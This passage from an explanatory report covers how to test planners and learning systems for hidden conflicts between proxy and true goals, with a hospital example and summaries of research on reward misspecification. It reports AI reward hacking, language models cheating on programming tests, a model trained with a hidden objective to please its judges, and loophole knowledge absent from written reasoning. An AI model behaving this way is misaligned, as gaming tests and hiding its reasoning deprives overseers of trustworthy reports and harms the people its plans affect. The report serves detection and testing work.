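This is small when bad plans are common, because the tester finds them, and when they are extremely rare, because the planner doesn't find them either. The table gives the maximum over all p when n and N are large.

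| Drafts the planner compares for each one the tester samples | Highest chance that only the planner finds a bad plan |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 95% |

Even if the tester samples as many drafts as the planner compares, the risk can therefore be as high as 25%. The hospital's planner also searches again every week. If it compares as many drafts each week as the tester sampled in total, it will have compared 52 times as many by the end of the year, and the maximum risk rises to 91%. To keep the risk at or below 3.5%, the tester has to sample ten times as many drafts as the planner will compare before the next round of tests.

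These figures apply when both sides draw drafts at random from the same source. If the planner uses a guided search, the tester needs one too.

### Nine faulty rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study, shows what this kind of miss can look like. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained systems in four simulations using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score called a reward. They gave each system a faulty proxy reward, then measured its performance on a "true" reward it had not been trained on. They made the systems stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks, increasing the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

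| Simulation | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too small | no | – |
| Traffic | penalty for lane changes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Covid-19 policy | too little weight on health | no | – |
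| Covid-19 policy | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | too little weight on smooth movement | no | – |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | no | – |
| Insulin dosing | health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

The third row is the best-known case. Cars join a busy motorway from a slip road, and the system controls some of them. Smaller networks merge their cars, which slows the traffic a little. Larger networks stop their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never have to slow down. Average speed rises, but the people in the stopped cars don't get to work. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. A tester who had followed the trend among the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

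The tally of five harmful rewards in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail, because the researchers designed these rewards to be faulty. Many patients would also call the "harm" in the insulin case an improvement, since larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, at a higher total cost.

The tally also depends on how the researchers increased strength. The reward that puts too little weight on smooth movement counts as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. In one of the traffic tests, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

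The correlation between proxy and true rewards only partly predicted harm. Pan and colleagues ran each trained system 30 times and correlated the two rewards. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward had fallen. Only average speed in the merging example had a negative correlation with the true reward, and it was among the worst cases. The pairs with very high correlations showed no harm. This supports checking correlations, but it comes from a handful of pairs, and Tsoi and Dönmez later saw truthfulness fall despite a correlation of 0.81 with helpfulness.

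The researchers then tested whether software could spot the bad systems without access to the true reward. They gave three detectors a trusted system whose results were acceptable, and each detector measured how differently new systems behaved from it. They judged the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad system a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for guessing. Each detector scored 88% or 89% on one of the five tasks, but their worst scores were 45%, 55% and 57%.

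Even these figures are rough, because each task had only 10 to 23 systems. The smallest had seven bad systems and three good ones, which makes 21 pairs of a bad and a good system, so reversing the ranking of one pair changes the AUROC by almost five points. One of the researchers decided which systems were bad. The study also left out ambiguous systems, so the task is likely to be harder in practice.

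### What later experiments add

The basic result has held up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained systems on faulty proxy rewards in five settings, three of them from the earlier study. In all five, unrestrained optimisation of the proxy produced a lower true reward than an ordinary policy did. In the traffic simulation, for example, the true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the ordinary policy. In the insulin case they reversed the roles, making cost the proxy and the patient's health the goal, and the harm was then plain. But they chose settings where researchers already expected trouble, so these results don't show how often proxies fail in general either.

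*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) was a broader study, covering 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments with five learning algorithms. ("Reward hacking" means getting a high reward by exploiting a fault in the reward.) Its detectors looked for six kinds of misbehaviour and found 81.7% of the cases, but about 22% of their alarms were false. The detection rate covers only misbehaviour that the study could label, so a kind of failure that nobody had listed would not count as a miss.

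*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that stronger systems do more harm. It tested programming systems on 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to a whole operating system. The systems could see tests of each feature on its own, but not other tests that used the same features in combination. Almost every system passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for models with better general ability, although it didn't disappear even for the best.

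The difference arises partly because the gap also counts honest failure: a weak model may be unable to make the features work together even if it isn't exploiting the tests. More search did not reliably help. The most severe gaps often grew with further attempts, probably because each one gave the systems another chance to fit the visible tests. A tester should therefore vary skill at the intended task separately from the amount of search for a high score, since increasing them can have opposite effects.

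Task size also mattered. Among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features. The reference solution passes both sets of tests, so the requirements don't conflict by the definition used here. But a tester who checks objectives one at a time may approve a plan that fails when it has to meet them together.

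### Correlated proxies and what they guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also define when a correlation can be trusted. They start from a base policy, an existing way of acting such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is "r-correlated" with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

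At the hospital, the base policy can be the past record, in which s stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Emergency output E and planned output P have a correlation of 0.90 in that record, so E is a 0.90-correlated proxy for P. If managers use E as a proxy and s can't exceed 0.6, the planner that maximises E ends with P = 0.40. This is above the past average of 0.25, so by the definition no reward hacking has occurred. If s is unrestricted, P falls to zero and reward hacking has occurred. The past average is a low standard because it includes many half-empty weeks.

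The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that quantity under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how far the planner's choices have moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the planner's choices, of a plan's probability under the planner divided by its probability under the base policy, minus 1. It is zero if the planner acts exactly as the base policy does. When the planner draws n plans from the record and keeps the one with the highest E, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

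| Drafts compared | Average E | Average P | Guaranteed average P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The last column shows what the managers could count on if they knew only the correlation and the past average and spread of P. The correlation alone guarantees an improvement with ten drafts but no longer does from about 40 drafts on, although P stays at 0.41 at this hospital.

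The formula applies only if the planner makes only choices that the base policy also made. The record contains no split of 0.8, so the correlation of 0.90 guarantees nothing about that split. The hospital's conflict appears in the new choices open to a stronger planner.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the formula to train systems with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With the best penalty setting, the systems beat the base policy in all five environments. Comparing the situations the systems reached, as well as their individual actions, was important. In the insulin simulation, for example, giving only slightly less insulin at each step led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. However, the researchers chose the best penalty setting using the true reward, which a hospital often can't measure.

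Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, more cautiously train the system to do as well as it can under the worst possible true reward whose correlation with the proxy is r. Their method achieved better worst-case reward than the earlier one. It also gives a slightly sharper guarantee, but the hospital's figures hardly change, with P at least 0.36 for ten drafts and at least 0.09 for 100.

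Someone still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. For a goal with the same average and spread as P but a correlation of 0.5 with E, the first formula guarantees only 0.17 with ten drafts. Another problem is that a system may enter situations that the base policy never reached. Their software estimates how often this happens. It reported no such cases in the pandemic and insulin simulations, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

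Training for longer on a repaired reward can also make results worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, corrected faulty rewards by having simulated judges, working from the true reward, compare a trained system's behaviour with that of a reference policy. They then trained new systems on the corrected rewards for longer than before. Results stayed as good or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation. A tester who had stopped at the original training length would have missed this decline.

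### Testing the tests with planted conflicts

A more direct way to estimate a miss rate is to plant conflicts and count how many the tests find. At the hospital, someone other than the tester could alter the simulator so that every emergency hour above 65 a week takes two hours of recovery-ward time from planned patients. The tester shouldn't know what the change is, or whether there is one. Some copies of the simulator should have no planted conflict, to measure how often the tests raise false alarms.

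If the tests find all 20 of 20 planted conflicts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. With one miss in 20, the upper limit is 22%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 planted conflicts with no misses, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

These limits apply only to conflicts like the planted ones. If each planted conflict affects one draft in 100, a tester who samples 1,000 drafts will almost certainly find all 20. If each affects one draft in 10,000, the same tester can expect to find about two. Whoever plants the conflicts should therefore vary how rare they are and cover the different ways a conflict can be hidden: behind waste, among three or more objectives, in an unusual week, or in a quantity that nobody listed. Reporting the results separately for each type shows where the tests stop working, whereas a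 single average would mostly reflect how many easy cases were included.

Researchers have begun to build test environments with known faults. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes games in which software can confirm that a language model has cheated. Most of the five models tested cheated more often as the games got harder. Testers therefore have reason to plant conflicts in difficult tasks too, because a planner that can easily meet its targets honestly has little to gain from exploiting a fault.

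The best-known blind audit is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model with a hidden objective to please the automatic judges used in training, even where those judges were known to be wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth team, which could exchange messages with the model but couldn't inspect its internal workings or training data, did not.

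The procedure carries over well to other planners, and the lesson that the tester's level of access matters probably does too. The success rate does not carry over, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. The teams were also looking for an objective that training had already put into the model, whereas a latent conflict comes from the limits on what plans can achieve and may not affect behaviour until the planner becomes stronger.

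### Why several tests can share one blind spot

If two tests each miss 30% of conflicts and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If both miss the same conflicts, they still miss 30%. With a correlation of φ between their misses, the combined rate is

0.09 + 0.21·φ

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%. The correlation can also be negative, when each test is good at finding what the other misses.

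The methods in this report probably tend to miss the same conflicts, because they usually rely on the same simulator. If the simulator leaves out recovery beds, no method that relies on it can find a conflict over them. Suppose 20% of real conflicts involve something the simulator leaves out, and each test independently misses one in eight of the rest. One test then misses 30% of real conflicts, two together miss about 21%, and five still miss about 20%. After two tests, the hospital would gain more from improving the simulator or trying the planner in one real theatre for a month than from running another test.

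Planted conflicts can show how much the tests overlap if the tester records which test found which conflict. They can't reveal what the simulator leaves out if all of them are planted inside it. Some should therefore come from outside the simulator, for example from past disputes that the hospital's staff remember but the simulator's builders don't.

Combining different kinds of evidence also helps. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a language model learning to write programs for a set of tests with known loopholes. They compared the model's written reasoning during the task with its answers to direct questions about possible solutions. About a third of the answers that recognised how to exploit a loophole had no counterpart in the written reasoning, so reading more of that reasoning would not have filled the gap.

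### Forecasting from weaker planners

Testing a planner at full strength may be expensive. An alternative is to test weaker versions and extend the trend. Gao and colleagues did this successfully for best-of-n selection. Pan and colleagues found sudden changes in behavior and warned that extending trends isn't enough to ensure safety. Newer studies suggest that forecasts can work when the fault already appears in the weaker runs.

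Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to forecast when language models in training would begin to cheat on programming problems. There were two known loopholes: a model could write its own tests, or it could pass by memorising the example answers. They counted cheating as having begun at the first training step where at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole.

For each programming problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat, or do neither. At every simulated step, it samples some answers, then adjusts the probabilities according to which answers earned a reward. Cheating on one problem can make cheating on others more likely. The researchers fitted these adjustments to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast the results of eight training plans for a model with 4 billion.

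The forecast of the median onset was typically off by 11.3%. Using five real runs of each training plan to predict the others gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varied a lot from run to run. The forecasts also ranked the training plans fairly well (Spearman coefficient 0.85). A simpler forecast, based on how often a model cheated before training, would have been unreliable, because some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the onset. Sampling more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare way of cheating. This is consistent with the calculation about unequal search.

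A hospital couldn't rely on this method to rule out a conflict. The smaller model had already shown both kinds of cheating, and the two models learned from the same set of problems. The simulator couldn't produce a loophole that no earlier run had found. An onset of 50% is also very late for a tester who wants to prevent harm.

Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier sign. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the faulty tests without solving the task. One program, for example, returned an object that compares as equal to anything. They asked the model whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Their warning score was the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

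The warning score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before cheating became established at a rate of 25%. The 0.35 threshold is descriptive, but the score also passed nearby values before cheating became established. Among versions of the model that were cheating less than 5% of the time, those with high warning scores were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. So two systems that behave equally well now can differ greatly in their risk of cheating later.

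The researchers then switched one model to a correct reward. Its cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but its warning score hardly changed. When they brought back the faulty reward, cheating became established again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. These results come from programming tasks with loopholes the researchers knew about. A planner that can't answer questions would need a different kind of probe.

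### When a new planner needs new tests

A clean result applies to the planner the tester examined, at the strength the tester used. Related systems can behave very differently. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited faults in 0.6% of cases, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This is only one comparison within one model family, but it is a good reason not to assume that one version's result holds for the next.

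For the hospital, the following changes would call for new tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The planner compares more drafts | strength test, and a sample ten times the planner's new total |
| It can use new splits, shorter slots or other theatres | correlations on a new sample, Pareto front, strength test |
| Managers add an objective or change a floor or weight | sets of goals, Pareto front, strength test on the new joint score |
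| It gets better information, such as accurate operation lengths | strength test and scenario sweep |
| Developers retrain it | all tests, including scenarios they have not seen |
| Someone corrects or extends the simulator | all tests |

A planner that keeps learning after deployment changes with every update, so its tests need to be repeated on a schedule. One month of good results is not enough reason to stop testing. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments in which language models began to cheat during training, stopped for a time, and in some cases started again. Cheating returned sooner when the researchers limited how much the models could gain from correct answers. After being given easier problems, one model never went back to cheating, but another still did. At the hospital, the equivalent of harder problems would be a winter when staff are short and the planner can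 no longer meet its targets honestly, so the tester should schedule a round of tests before then.
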